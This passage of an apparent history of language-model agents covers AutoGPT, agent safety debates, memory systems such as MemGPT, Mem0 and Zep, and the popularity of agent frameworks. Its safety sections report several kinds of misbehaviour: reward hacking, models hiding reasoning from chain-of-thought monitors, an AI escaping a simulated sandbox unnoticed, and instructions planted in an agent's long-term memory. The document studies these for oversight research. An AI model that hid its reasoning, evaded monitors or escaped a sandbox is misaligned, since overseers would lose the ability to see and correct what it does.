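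Herd did not think this solved alignment. A person could choose a bad goal, the agent could misread a good one or lose track of it while working on subtasks, and further training could change the agent's behaviour. A commenter added that agents might find it more efficient to think in a compressed language of their own. The reply was that the gain would probably be modest, and that developers would want to keep English because it made faults easier to find.

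Two philosophers, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, used the same idea to estimate risk. Both were then fellows at the Center for AI Safety, which had raised the alarm in its newsletter. They used the term "language agent" for a system that stores its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences in files, with program code determining how the language model uses them. They counted AutoGPT and BabyAGI as examples.

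They compared language agents with systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which developers reward results with a numerical score and the system learns whatever behaviour scores well. In one experiment, researchers wanted such a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to flip the red brick over instead. In another, a system trained where keys were scarce and chests were plentiful kept collecting keys when it had more than it could use. With a language agent, the user can write "put the red brick on the blue one", or explain that keys are only for opening chests. People can also read its plans, or have a weaker AI read them, and stop the agent if it is trying to gain power.

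Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then adjusted a 2021 estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. He had estimated the probability that people would build AGI, lose control of it, and so cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Carlsmith | With large reductions | With smaller reductions |
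|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some systems meet conditions that lead them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| That amounts to an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

The multiplication is right, but the reductions are illustrative. The philosophers found it hard to assign precise probabilities, so they tried dividing the probabilities of two of the steps by ten, and then tried dividing them by two instead. Language agents make catastrophe 200 times less likely if the divisor is ten, but only about five times less likely if it is two.

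The estimate also excludes deliberate catastrophes, so it doesn't address the concern raised in the newsletter about a single reckless user. An agent that faithfully follows plain instructions will also follow instructions like those given to ChaosGPT.

One of their supporting arguments applied poorly to AutoGPT. They thought the language model inside an agent would find it very hard to pursue secret goals, partly because nobody told it that its answers were driving an agent. They were thinking of the characters in a simulated town, whose program sent the model separate questions, such as how important a particular memory was. AutoGPT's prompt, by contrast, included a list of commands and an instruction to make decisions independently.

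A commenter pressed Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini on this, expecting developers to train models specifically to act as agents. They answered that such a system wasn't what they meant by a language agent, and that they had only shown that safer designs existed. The commenter accepted that but doubted that people would stick to the safer designs if others worked better or made more money. This doubt matters a great deal to the estimate, which already included a judgement that language agents would probably catch on. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conceded that if language agents performed worse, money would move towards reinforcement learning.

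### Clumsy agents as a warning

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in April that AutoGPT had accomplished "absolutely nothing", though he acknowledged that a few people had found it useful for market research. He expected the tools around it to improve quickly, and guessed that agents would start to matter economically once they had something like a GPT-4.5, or otherwise in about a year.

Mowshowitz was nevertheless glad that hobbyists had started so early. He thought AI systems would ideally answer questions and pursue no goals, but people had shown that they would wrap code around any model they could get to make it an agent, so he wanted them to do it while the models were weak. He called the danger an "agent overhang", in which models grow very capable before anyone turns them into agents, and highly capable agents then appear all at once. If agents came early, people would see the failures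 build up gradually and have chances to correct course. He also wanted deliberate tests, such as finding out whether an AI character could take over an online game.

One reader called this bad reasoning because the evidence that people wouldn't hold back was AutoGPT itself, and the safety community had resisted only weakly. The reader noted that the community's policy specialists didn't seem to be calling for a ban on agents or the withdrawal of ChatGPT's plugins. This was a fair objection, since the failure of a request that hardly anyone made is weak evidence of what a serious campaign could have done. However, such a campaign would have had to persuade almost everyone with an API key.

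### Christiano's case for sharing

Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, made a more detailed case for publishing shortly before ARC Evals released its study. He wanted the team to release more than it planned to, including its tasks, its results, and frank accounts of what agents did well and badly. He also supported publishing small improvements in agent design that were hard to separate from the results. He did not recommend that safety researchers speed up agents on purpose.

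Christiano had two arguments for sharing, and thought either was sufficient. The first was that knowledge reduces risk. Developers who underestimate a model will take too few precautions, and even a careful laboratory can fail if it wrongly assumes that its model cannot tell a test from real use. Governments, he thought, respond mainly to what AI can visibly do. Publication would also help people who wanted to build agents faster, but they already knew the models well and were spending heavily, so officials and other outsiders had more to learn. He thought a realistic gain in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the downsides.

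In a related discussion, a sceptic doubted that anyone had a workable plan for responding if a dangerous capability was found, and preferred to impose hard limits on AI immediately. Another commenter feared that laboratories would compete for the top score on ARC's tests, and suggested publishing only the best result on each task. The reply was that the team had so far published only the number of agents that completed each task, which also made models harder to compare.

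Secrecy also had drawbacks. One commenter wrote that some safety researchers had expected programs like AgentGPT, but that the boom had surprised many others. Rules against sharing risky ideas could leave them unprepared again, though the commenter would have kept most of those rules for the time being.

Christiano's second argument was that faster progress on agents might do no harm overall. One of his reasons was that easy improvements could build up unused. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they were spending only millions on turning those models into agents, and agent design mattered, these improvements would accumulate like "dry tinder". Once agents became profitable, investment would surge and developers would make all the improvements in a short time, on much stronger models. Making them early would speed up progress at first but slow it later, when the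 systems were more dangerous.

He guessed that if better agents bring AI progress forward by one day now, the world gets about half a day back later, though he was sympathetic to anything from zero to 0.9 days. He also thought a later day was worth more than a present one, because researchers could study systems closer to the dangerous ones and governments would be paying attention. If *r* is the number of days returned and *v* is the value of a later day, measured in present days, then speeding up by a day is worthwhile when *r* × *v* is greater than 1.

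With Christiano's guesses of *r* = 0.5 and *v* = 2 for technical research, the trade breaks even. He thought *v* was higher for policy, which would make the trade a good one. But if *r* is only 0.1, a later day has to be worth more than ten present days for the trade to be good. Nobody had measured either number. Christiano described himself as ambivalent about speeding up agents, which was enough for his purpose because it meant that any acceleration from publishing test results would do little harm.

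Readers found two weak points in the calculation. First, people who build agents now get better at building them and will apply those skills to the next model, which lowers *r*. Second, the calculation assumes that there will be a later period to save time for. If the next big jump in capability were catastrophic, the half day would never be recovered.

Scaffolds also seem to have held less unused potential than the argument's proponents supposed. In the tests of AutoGPT and later agents, the larger gains came with better models, and publishing or withholding a scaffold in 2023 would have had little effect on those gains.

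### Would capable agents stay readable?

Christiano had another reason to think that better agents might do no harm. For any given level of ability, he preferred a scaffold that linked weaker models through steps people could follow, rather than one larger model that did everything internally. He wrote that AutoGPT pursued its goal through individual steps that a person would rate highly. He also expected smaller models to be less likely to deceive their developers.

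Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, agreed that ARC Evals should share what it learned about agents' abilities but rejected this part. He said that AutoGPT's readable subtasks didn't work and that he knew of almost no task on which splitting up the work beat a good prompt. He expected capable agents to come from end-to-end training, in which developers put a model in a complicated environment and reward it for the final result without specifying how to reach it. Such training doesn't reward a model for working in steps that a person can follow. Habryka predicted that models' written reasoning would become a less faithful guide to what they were doing as they learned to do the same work internally. He thought end-to-end training was among the worst ways to build AI for keeping it aligned.

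Christiano replied that models did much better when they wrote out their steps, and that they had learned to do so by copying human reasoning. He offered to bet that the gap between instant answers and answers with written reasoning and tools would keep growing. He expected end-to-end training to add little, and thought the resulting models would still break tasks into understandable pieces, at least on the surface. He conceded that a better model would need to write less to answer the same question. He added that publishing improvements to scaffolds would hardly help anyone with end-to-end training.

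Another commenter offered Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft by writing code, as a counterexample to Habryka. The Voyager paper had shown that the separate parts of the agent's scaffold mattered. Habryka accepted the example but suspected that outsiders built elaborate scaffolds because they couldn't train the best models. He thought OpenAI would probably use reinforcement learning and need only a little scaffolding. The company had already taken a small step in that direction in June with function calling.

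### Would somebody have built it anyway?

A commenter on Christiano's post suggested starting with the simpler test of whether people would soon have built the same thing anyway. If someone was about to make ChaosGPT, an evaluator who first tried something similar in a controlled setting would do no harm and might learn something. Making a better ChaosGPT that nobody else would have tried, or making it much sooner than others would have, was probably a bad idea. The commenter admitted that people often can't know in advance which case they are in.

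If Richards had kept AutoGPT's code private that spring, the public would still have had a GPT-4 agent loop within days. The *ReAct* paper, LangChain and Willison's short program were already public, and Nakajima had described his own agent two days before Richards demonstrated AutoGPT. Christiano made a similar point about chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to write out its reasoning. Several people discovered it independently within two months of GPT-3's release.

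AutoGPT's tools pass the test less easily, since BabyAGI had none at first. But other developers soon added some, so withholding AutoGPT's might have delayed agents with tools by a few weeks at most. The effect of AutoGPT's fame is the hardest to judge. Without it, another program might have collected 100,000 stars in April, or hobbyists might have spread their effort over a dozen smaller projects and improved them more slowly.

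The test also has a flaw when many people apply it at once. Suppose twenty programmers have similar designs and each has a 10% chance of publishing. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88%. Each can then correctly say that keeping quiet would probably have made no difference, although all twenty together could have prevented publication. This is close to the unilateralist's curse described in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

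The commenter had considered a version of this problem in which every major laboratory builds something dangerous because it expects the others to. The commenter argued that this didn't apply to ChaosGPT, since somebody was going to make it whatever the laboratories did. "Somebody else would have done it" was therefore a good excuse for Richards, but a poor one for OpenAI, because no one else could have supplied GPT-4.

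### Readable reasoning since 2023

Habryka was right that laboratories would turn to end-to-end training. They used reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. At first, though, the result looked closer to Christiano's prediction, because people could still read most of what the models wrote. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, called this a "unique opportunity" for safety, since overseers could search the text for signs that a model intended to misbehave. The paper also warned that the opportunity might be fragile.

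*Chain of Thought Monitorability* also casts doubt on the "thoughts" that AutoGPT showed its users. The paper explains that when an ordinary model writes out its thoughts because a prompt asks for them, that text is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as any other reply. AutoGPT's "thoughts" field was text of this kind. It was easy to read, but Herd, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini probably trusted such text too much.

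Reading the newer models' reasoning did help. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that it could be far more effective than watching only actions and final answers, and *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning, which would make it hard for them to hide anything there. A commenter on Christiano's old post had said that Habryka's prediction was largely falsified, because models struggled to combine even two or three facts without writing anything down.

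In May 2026, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), drew on 25 expert interviews to describe ways oversight could deteriorate. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

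The clearest result came from mathematics problems that models had to solve without writing out their steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The best of the models tested earlier solved problems that would take such a student about six minutes. An agent that can do this much reasoning unseen can also make a fair-sized plan without leaving any of it in a log.

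Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The researchers had told them to leave it out, so the test doesn't measure how often models hide things without being told to.

Reinforcement learning seems to account for only part of the change, though Habryka had predicted it would be the cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traced the growth in unwritten reasoning to some changes in architecture and to better pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning mainly gave models more control over what they wrote. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, likewise found that the better a model was at predicting text,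 the more it could later do without writing out its reasoning.

Astra's architecture may have made the problem worse. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed reports that the model uses "recurrent depth", a technique for reasoning outside the usual sequence of written steps. OpenAI acknowledges, in a description quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

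An agent's commands are still readable, because a scaffold has to carry them out. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers now commonly have one AI check another's actions and written reasoning, much as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had proposed. But a monitor learns less from commands alone. 凤凰网 reported on an AISI test in which the monitor saw only the agent's actions while models tried to escape from a weak simulated sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and even so it refused to try in 64% of the runs.

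The readability that people valued in 2023 therefore depended heavily on the models of the time, and publishing a scaffold can't preserve it. If someone connects AutoGPT's old loop to a 2026 model, the model will still fill in the "thoughts" field, but it may have done its planning without writing it down. This undercuts the claim that spreading agent designs makes AI safer. Christiano's argument about knowledge doesn't depend on readable agents, and it may have become stronger, because people need published tests of what an agent can do more when they can learn less from its own account of its plans.

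## Long-term memory, from vector databases to MemGPT, 2023 and 2024

An agent's written reasoning mostly matters while the agent is running, but the text it saves can affect its behaviour weeks later, long after anyone has tested it. In spring 2023 hobbyist agents handled saved text crudely, storing it with embeddings and pasting the closest matches into the next prompt. Over the next two years university researchers and start-ups worked on the harder questions of what to save, what to retrieve, and what to do when two memories conflict.

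### Generative Agents and the memory stream

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) presented one of the most influential designs in April 2023, within weeks of AutoGPT. It described a simulated town in which a language model controlled 25 characters. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had this town in mind when they argued that language agents were safer. The researchers, from Stanford and Google, used GPT-3.5 because GPT-4 was still invitation-only, so OpenAI's waiting list affected universities as well as hobbyists.

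Each character had a memory stream, which was a list of dated sentences such as "The refrigerator is empty". The list soon outgrew the context window, and when the researchers tried summarising it, the characters gave vague answers. The program therefore scored every memory against the current situation and put the highest-scoring ones into the prompt until it was full:

*score* = *a* × recency + *b* × importance + *c* × relevance

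The researchers set all three weights to 1. Recency is 0.995<sup>*h*</sup>, where *h* is the number of hours of game time since the program last retrieved the memory. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gave each memory when the program stored it. Cleaning a room got 2, and asking a crush out got 8. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the memory and the situation. Before adding the three, the program rescaled each one so that the lowest value in the stream became 0 and the highest 1.

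Suppose someone asks a character when a party starts, and the stream contains both an old start time and a new one. Across the whole stream, the time since last retrieval runs from 0 to 48 hours, importance from 1 to 9, and similarity from 0.10 to 0.90.

| Memory | Hours since last retrieval | Importance | Similarity | Score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The party starts at 4 pm. | 40 | 5 | 0.86 | 0.15 + 0.50 + 0.95 = 1.60 |
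| Isabella has moved the party to 5 pm. | 2 | 5 | 0.82 | 0.95 + 0.50 + 0.90 = 2.35 |

A search by similarity alone, like BabyAGI's, would rank the outdated time first. Recency corrects this only if the program has not retrieved the old memory recently, because each retrieval resets *h* to zero. If the program had retrieved the old time an hour ago, that memory would score 2.43 and rank first again.

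The formula has lasted anyway. Most memory systems based on retrieval still use it, according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026).

The second part of the design was reflection, in which the model drew conclusions from the stored observations. When the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times per game day, the program went through these steps:

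1. It gave the model the character's 100 latest memories and asked for three general questions they could answer.
2. It searched the stream for memories that bore on each question.
3. It asked the model for five insights, each with the numbers of the memories that supported it.
4. It added the insights to the stream, where later reflections could build on them.

Klaus, a student character, was asked whom he would like to spend an hour with. Without reflections, he chose the neighbour he passed most often but barely knew. With them, he chose Maria, who shared his interest in research. The program also stored plans in the stream. Without a plan, the model would have had Klaus eat lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00, because lunch was plausible at each of those times.

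To test the design, Park and colleagues had 100 people watch replays of the characters' lives and rank answers to interview questions by how believable they were. The researchers turned the rankings into ratings similar to those in chess.

| Who answered | Rating |
|---|---|
| Characters with observations, plans and reflections | 29.89 |
| Characters without reflections | 26.88 |
| Characters without reflections or plans | 25.64 |
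| Online workers writing as the characters | 22.95 |
| Characters without access to the memory stream | 21.21 |

Plain observations account for 4.43 of the 8.68 points between the lowest and highest scores, so about half of the benefit came from a log with a decent search. Reflection added another 3.01 points. The judges rated believability rather than accuracy, so a confident false memory could still score well.

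Memory also let news spread between characters. At the start, only Isabella knew about the Valentine's Day party she was planning. Two game days later, 13 of the 25 characters knew about it, and five of the 12 she had invited came. The simulation took several real days and cost thousands of dollars in tokens, even on the cheap model.

### Why AutoGPT removed its vector databases

AutoGPT's maintainers were also trying to improve its memory. Version 0.3.0, released in May 2023, added a running summary of earlier actions and a memory test with ten levels, four of which AutoGPT could pass. In version 0.4.0, released before 19 June, the maintainers removed support for Pinecone, Milvus, Weaviate and Redis, leaving only a file on the user's computer.

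According to *Memory*, a page of AutoGPT's documentation, work on the memory system had made the four databases incompatible. The notes for version 0.4.0 in AutoGPT's *Releases* describe the removal as a "stop-gap measure" to make development simpler and faster. The maintainers planned to bring back Redis once another project had fixed a fault, and left the future of the other three open to discussion.

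Some commentators thought that AutoGPT had never needed a vector database. Xiao (2023), in *Auto-GPT Unmasked*, called it "an overkill solution" on 13 April. The article predates the maintainers' removal of the database, so it is not evidence of why they removed it, but the argument is sound and easy to check.

AutoGPT could create memories only as fast as the model replied. Xiao estimated that a GPT-4 call took ten seconds and a step cost 28.8 cents. At one memory per step, 100,000 memories would take 11.6 days of continuous running and cost $28,800. A laptop can check that many one by one in under a second. AutoGPT would have needed 116 days to produce a million embeddings, and Xiao reported that checking that many one by one took 2.7 seconds.

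In practice the collections were far smaller, because AutoGPT erased most of these databases every time it started. Redis users could turn this off, but with most of the other databases, "long-term memory" lasted only until the end of a run.

Zilliz argued the opposite in *Auto GPT Explained*, calling a file "not a scalable solution". Zilliz sells a hosted version of Milvus, one of the databases AutoGPT dropped, and Xiao's employer, Jina AI, sells other search technology. Zilliz had a point about very large collections. AutoGPT's file stored each number in an embedding as about 20 characters of text, so 100,000 embeddings would take up about three gigabytes. Users could also load documents into memory before a run, which created entries much faster than the agent did. But the agent itself would produce only about 31 megabytes of embeddings in a thousand-step run.

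The local file did not work well at first either. Version 0.4.3, released on 28 June according to AutoGPT's *Tags*, included a change to load saved memories back from the file. A month later, AutoGPT's *Auto-GPT v0.4.6* listed "more warnings about memory being disabled" among the improvements. AutoGPT, the most famous agent of 2023, apparently lacked working long-term memory for part of that summer, though it kept gaining stars.

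AgentGPT's developers, by contrast, added a vector database, Weaviate, but *v.0.7.0-beta* described only one use for it, filtering out repeated tasks. This was a sensible way to tackle loops, but it fell far short of letting an agent learn from experience, and the developers described long-term memory as "still a work in progress".

### How MemGPT managed its own memory

In these early systems, the scaffold decided which memories went into the prompt. In October 2023, Packer, Wooders and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published *MemGPT*, which gave much of that job to the model. The design borrowed the idea of virtual memory from operating systems, which move data between a computer's small, fast memory and its large, slow disk so that programs seem to have more fast memory than they do.

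MemGPT divided the prompt into fixed instructions, a working context, and a queue of recent messages. The working context was a short text containing key facts about the user and the agent's persona. The queue began with a summary of older messages. MemGPT also had two databases outside the prompt. Recall storage kept every message, and archival storage kept documents and longer notes. The model could search both databases and edit the working context by calling functions.

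With GPT-4's window of 8,192 tokens and the researchers' suggested settings, a long conversation would go like this:

1. The user sends a message. The scaffold adds it to the queue, saves a copy in recall storage and sends the prompt to the model.
2. If the message mentions that the user has moved from Lisbon to Oslo, the model can call a function to correct the notepad.
3. When the prompt reaches 70% of the window, or about 5,700 tokens, the scaffold adds a warning that space is running out. The model can then save anything important.
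4. When the window is full, the scaffold removes about 4,100 tokens of messages, or roughly 80 messages of average length. The model writes a new summary from the old summary and the removed messages.
5. If the user later asks about something in a removed message, the model can search recall storage. The results arrive a page at a time, and the model can ask for another page or try a different search before it answers.

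Microsoft's sample program from early 2023 had deleted the oldest messages without notifying the model, whereas MemGPT sent the model a warning first and kept the original messages. MemGPT could also run the model on a schedule, so an agent could act on its memories without a message from a user.

MemGPT relied on the model's ability to call functions correctly, which OpenAI had improved that June. Outsiders had thus used a laboratory's improvement to build a more autonomous system. MemGPT did much worse at answering questions about documents with GPT-3.5, a weaker model that was worse at calling functions.

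### What MemGPT's tests measured

The best-known test used written conversations between pairs of people playing invented characters. Each pair had five sessions of about a dozen messages. A language model then wrote a question that only someone who remembered the earlier sessions could answer, and another model graded the replies.

| Model | Alone, with a summary | With MemGPT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 38.7% | 66.9% |
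| GPT-4 | 32.1% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 35.3% | 93.4% |

The gains were large, but the comparison favoured MemGPT. It could search the full transcript, while the models without it saw only a summary that left out details. Five sessions of a dozen messages, at the researchers' average of 50 tokens per message, come to about 3,000 tokens. That would have fitted easily into GPT-4's context window, so the test did not show that GPT-4 needed MemGPT to remember these conversations.

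Packer and colleagues also gave the systems different instructions, telling MemGPT to give its best guess and the models on their own to reply "NO ANSWER" if they lacked information. The grader was told to be generous and accept any reply that touched on the right topic, which rewards guessing. The test is good evidence that searching a transcript works better than reading a poor summary of it. A later test, LongMemEval, also measures whether a system can update its knowledge, reason about time and decline to answer, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026).

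A second experiment tested multi-step lookup, an ability that a longer prompt could not easily replace. The researchers made 140 pairs of random codes, in which looking up one code gave another. Sometimes the second code began another pair, and the model had to follow the chain to its end. GPT-3.5 failed every time when the chain had one extra link, and GPT-4 failed every time at three. With MemGPT, GPT-4 succeeded at every length tested, up to four extra links, because it could look up one code at a time. The newer GPT-4 Turbo did worse with MemGPT than GPT-4 did, because it often stopped looking too early.

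MemGPT had a similar problem when searching a large collection of Wikipedia articles. The right article was often outside the first dozen results, and although MemGPT could page through the results until it found the article, it often stopped too early. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related weakness called "memory blindness", in which a fact is in storage but nothing in the prompt indicates that it exists, so the model never searches for it. AutoGPT's users had the same problem with notes saved to files.

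Larger context windows reduced the need for these memory systems. GPT-4 Turbo could take in 128,000 tokens, nearly 16 times as many as the original GPT-4. On a list that Packer and colleagues compiled in January 2024, the open-weight model Yi-34B-200k had the largest window, at 200,000 tokens. But they cited research showing that models use the middle of a long prompt less reliably than the beginning or end. A bigger window also doesn't by itself carry information from one conversation to the next.

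### Letta, Mem0 and Zep

The Berkeley group published MemGPT's code with its research. Later versions let users run MemGPT as a server, and MemGPT's *Releases* describes an early developer portal in version 0.3.13. Developers could then build products on MemGPT without working inside the research code. The project eventually became Letta, a company and a platform for building agents with memory.

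Mem0 and Zep are memory layers that developers add to agents built with other tools. Both have a way to handle new facts that contradict old ones, which the early vector databases lacked.

Mem0 has a language model extract facts from a conversation and compare each one with similar stored facts. The model then adds the new fact, updates or deletes an old one, or does nothing, according to *GASim* (2026). If the user moves from Lisbon to Oslo, the model should update the address. This process keeps the memory short, but one wrong decision can erase a correct fact.

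When a fact changes, Zep keeps the old one and records when it stopped being true. It stores information as a graph, a network of people, things and the links between them. According to *ElephantBroker* (2026), each link has four dates, two for the real world and two for the database. If a user moved on 1 May but mentioned it only on 10 May, the first date would belong to the real world and the second to the database.

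| Fact | True from | True until | Entered in the database | Marked as out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in Lisbon | 1 January | 1 May | 3 March | 10 May |
| Lives in Oslo | 1 May | – | 10 May | – |

If an agent sent a parcel to Lisbon on 5 May, somebody could tell from these dates that it did so because the user had already moved but the database did not yet include the move. A system that overwrites the old address loses that explanation unless it also keeps a log. Mem0's optional graph version also marks outdated links as invalid instead of deleting them.

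Zep records dates, but *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026), which proposes a competing system, argues that Zep ignores time when it retrieves memories. If so, an agent could receive the wrong address for the period in question even though the correct dates were in the database.

These products did not replace vector databases, and Mem0 can run on one, Pinecone. Mem0's *vector databases and memory for ai agents* argues that "similarity is a proxy for relevance, not the same thing". In its example, the answer to a question depends on the user's technical background, but a search might rank the user's home town higher. Mem0 sells the layer that is supposed to fix this, but its argument agrees with the results from the simulated town, where the score included more than similarity.

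### Memory inside the laboratories' products

OpenAI began offering its own memory features soon after MemGPT appeared. The Assistants API, released in November 2023, stored conversations on OpenAI's servers, so developers no longer had to send the whole transcript with each request. In February 2024 OpenAI began testing a feature that let ChatGPT remember facts between conversations, and from April 2025 ChatGPT could draw on all of a user's past chats.

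By then hobbyists had been giving OpenAI's models an external memory for two years. With its own memory feature, OpenAI gained some control over the memories it stored itself, since it could inspect them, delete them or change how the feature worked.

Coding agents have since popularized a much simpler kind of memory, a text file of notes and instructions that the agent reads when it starts work. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* traces these files, such as CLAUDE.md, to the idea that an agent should manage its own memory. Loading the file automatically avoids a problem AutoGPT had when its model failed to open the right file.

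### Mistakes and instructions that persist

A chatbot's mistake usually disappears when the conversation ends, but a scaffold with long-term memory can put it into later prompts, where the model may treat it as an established fact.

The simulated town produced several such mistakes. Isabella correctly recalled that another character, Sam, was running for mayor, but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her. One character remembered what he had to discuss at her party but not whether there was a party. Complete inventions were rare. When Park and colleagues checked 453 answers about whether characters knew one another, they found six false ones, or 1.3%. But even rare errors can accumulate. If a character repeats a false detail in conversation, the listener's memory stream records it. Reflection can then turn the detail into a general conclusion, and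 each retrieval makes the memory count as recent again.

People can also plant false memories deliberately. Park and colleagues warned about "memory hacking", in which a carefully written conversation convinces an agent that an event happened when it did not. They did not test for it. The risk grows when an agent reads web pages and emails from strangers, because these can contain instructions of the kind OpenAI warned developers about in June 2023. The effect of such instructions normally ends with the session if the agent has no lasting memory, but it may continue if the agent saves them.

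How much damage a planted instruction could do depends on where it is stored. MemGPT includes its notepad in every prompt, so an instruction there would reach the model at every step, while one in archival storage would reach it only when a search retrieved it. In Mem0, a convincing lie could instead lead the model to update or delete the true fact. A system like Zep would at least keep the earlier fact for a person to find.

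Removing a bad memory takes more than deleting one line. In MemGPT, an instruction from a web page might survive in the notepad, the summary at the front of the queue, recall storage and archival storage. In the simulated town, someone would also have to find every reflection based on the false memory. The citations attached to each reflection would help, but few hobbyist agents in 2023 had anything similar.

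Memory also makes safety tests less informative, because an agent's behaviour can change without any change to its model. For example, other characters suggested adding a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event to Isabella's party, and she rarely refused. Later, when asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it, although the researchers had not given her that interest. They attributed this partly to OpenAI's training, which seemed to make the characters too agreeable. This is a single anecdote about a harmless change, but only her stored experiences had changed, not the model or the code.

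A test of a new agent covers the model, the scaffold and an empty memory. After a month of use, the agent's prompts may contain hundreds of sentences that no tester has seen. The ARC Evals study of August 2023 could not have detected such a change, because its agents had no searchable long-term memory and tried each task only once. Testers could start agents with realistic memories or repeat the tests later, but they could not cover every user's history.

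Park and colleagues suggested that platforms log such agents' inputs and outputs so that people could detect misuse and intervene. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* also recommends detailed logs of memory operations for finding faults, and notes that few current systems keep them. A company that runs agents for its customers could keep these logs, but someone who runs an agent at home decides alone whether to keep a log and could delete it.

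Park and colleagues had hoped that the effort of building such a system, which took them about a year, would deter some people who wanted to misuse it. But they also put the simulation's code online, so nobody else had to repeat that work. MemGPT's code was public too.

The agent's memories were stored on the user's computer in ordinary English, which any other language model can read. MemGPT worked with three different OpenAI models. If a laboratory cut off access to its model, the user could connect the same database to another one, and the agent would continue with its old notes, including any false or planted ones.

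## Which projects lasted, and what others came to depend on

MemGPT's researchers and AutoGPT's creator both published their code, but that didn't guarantee anyone would build on it. By 2026 the oldest agent frameworks had more than three years of public history on GitHub, and two groups of researchers used such records to separate how much attention a project got from how much people worked on it or built with it. AutoGPT had by far the most stars, but it was not among the ten frameworks that appeared most often in other people's agent projects. LangChain had fewer stars, but hundreds of thousands of other programs came to depend on it.

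### Contributors per thousand stars

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom worked at the network equipment company Cisco, collected the GitHub history of 15 open-source agent frameworks up to March 2026. The data included 808,042 stars, 73,997 pull requests and 86,241 commits (saved changes to the code). They counted anyone who had written a pull request or a commit as a contributor, except accounts whose names suggested automation, which left 12,594 people. The table lists nine of the frameworks in order of contributor density.

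| Framework | What it is | Stars | Contributors | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pydantic AI | A framework that checks the form of an agent's data | 15,950 | 675 | 42.3 |
| LangChain | A general library for language model programs | 130,000 | 5,362 | 41.2 |
| Google ADK | Google's own agent kit | 18,460 | 621 | 33.6 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | OpenAI's own agent kit | 19,699 | 438 | 22.2 |
| AutoGen | A Microsoft framework whose agents work by talking to each other | 55,842 | 869 | 15.6 |
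| CrewAI | Agents with set roles and tasks, organised as a "crew" | 46,105 | 645 | 14.0 |
| AutoGPT | The 2023 agent, later a platform | 182,405 | 1,716 | 9.4 |
| Langflow | A visual tool for assembling agents | 146,655 | 707 | 4.8 |
| MetaGPT | Agents that imitate the staff of a software company | 65,424 | 257 | 3.9 |

AutoGPT had 40% more stars than LangChain and about a third as many contributors. The study's abstract gives AutoGPT "fewer than 9" contributors per 1,000 stars, but the body gives 9.4, which matches the counts of 1,716 contributors and 182,405 stars.

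The ratio depends a good deal on who counts as a contributor. Star History listed only 868 contributors for AutoGPT in November 2026, which would make its density 4.6. A separate count for LangChain from July 2025, with 3,798 contributors and 119,000 stars, gives a density of 32. By those lower counts, LangChain's density is nearly seven times AutoGPT's, rather than a little over four times.

Density is also an imperfect measure of usefulness because some projects are easier to contribute to. LangChain was largely a collection of small connectors, and a programmer could add one without understanding the rest of the library. Its *Announcing our $10M seed round led by Benchmark* (2023) listed more than 50 tools for loading documents and connections to over 20 model suppliers, and credited most of them to the community. AutoGPT was a single program. Many people who starred it probably wanted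 to try an agent or remember the name, and had no plans to write code for one.

The sample also favours successful projects, because Zhang and colleagues chose frameworks that were prominent in early 2026. It contains few projects that had been abandoned by then, and BabyAGI, AgentGPT and SuperAGI are missing. AutoGPT looks weak compared with the other survivors, but a census of every agent project from 2023 would probably include many that did worse. The data also exclude private copies inside companies, where much of the serious use may happen.

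### Were the stars genuine?

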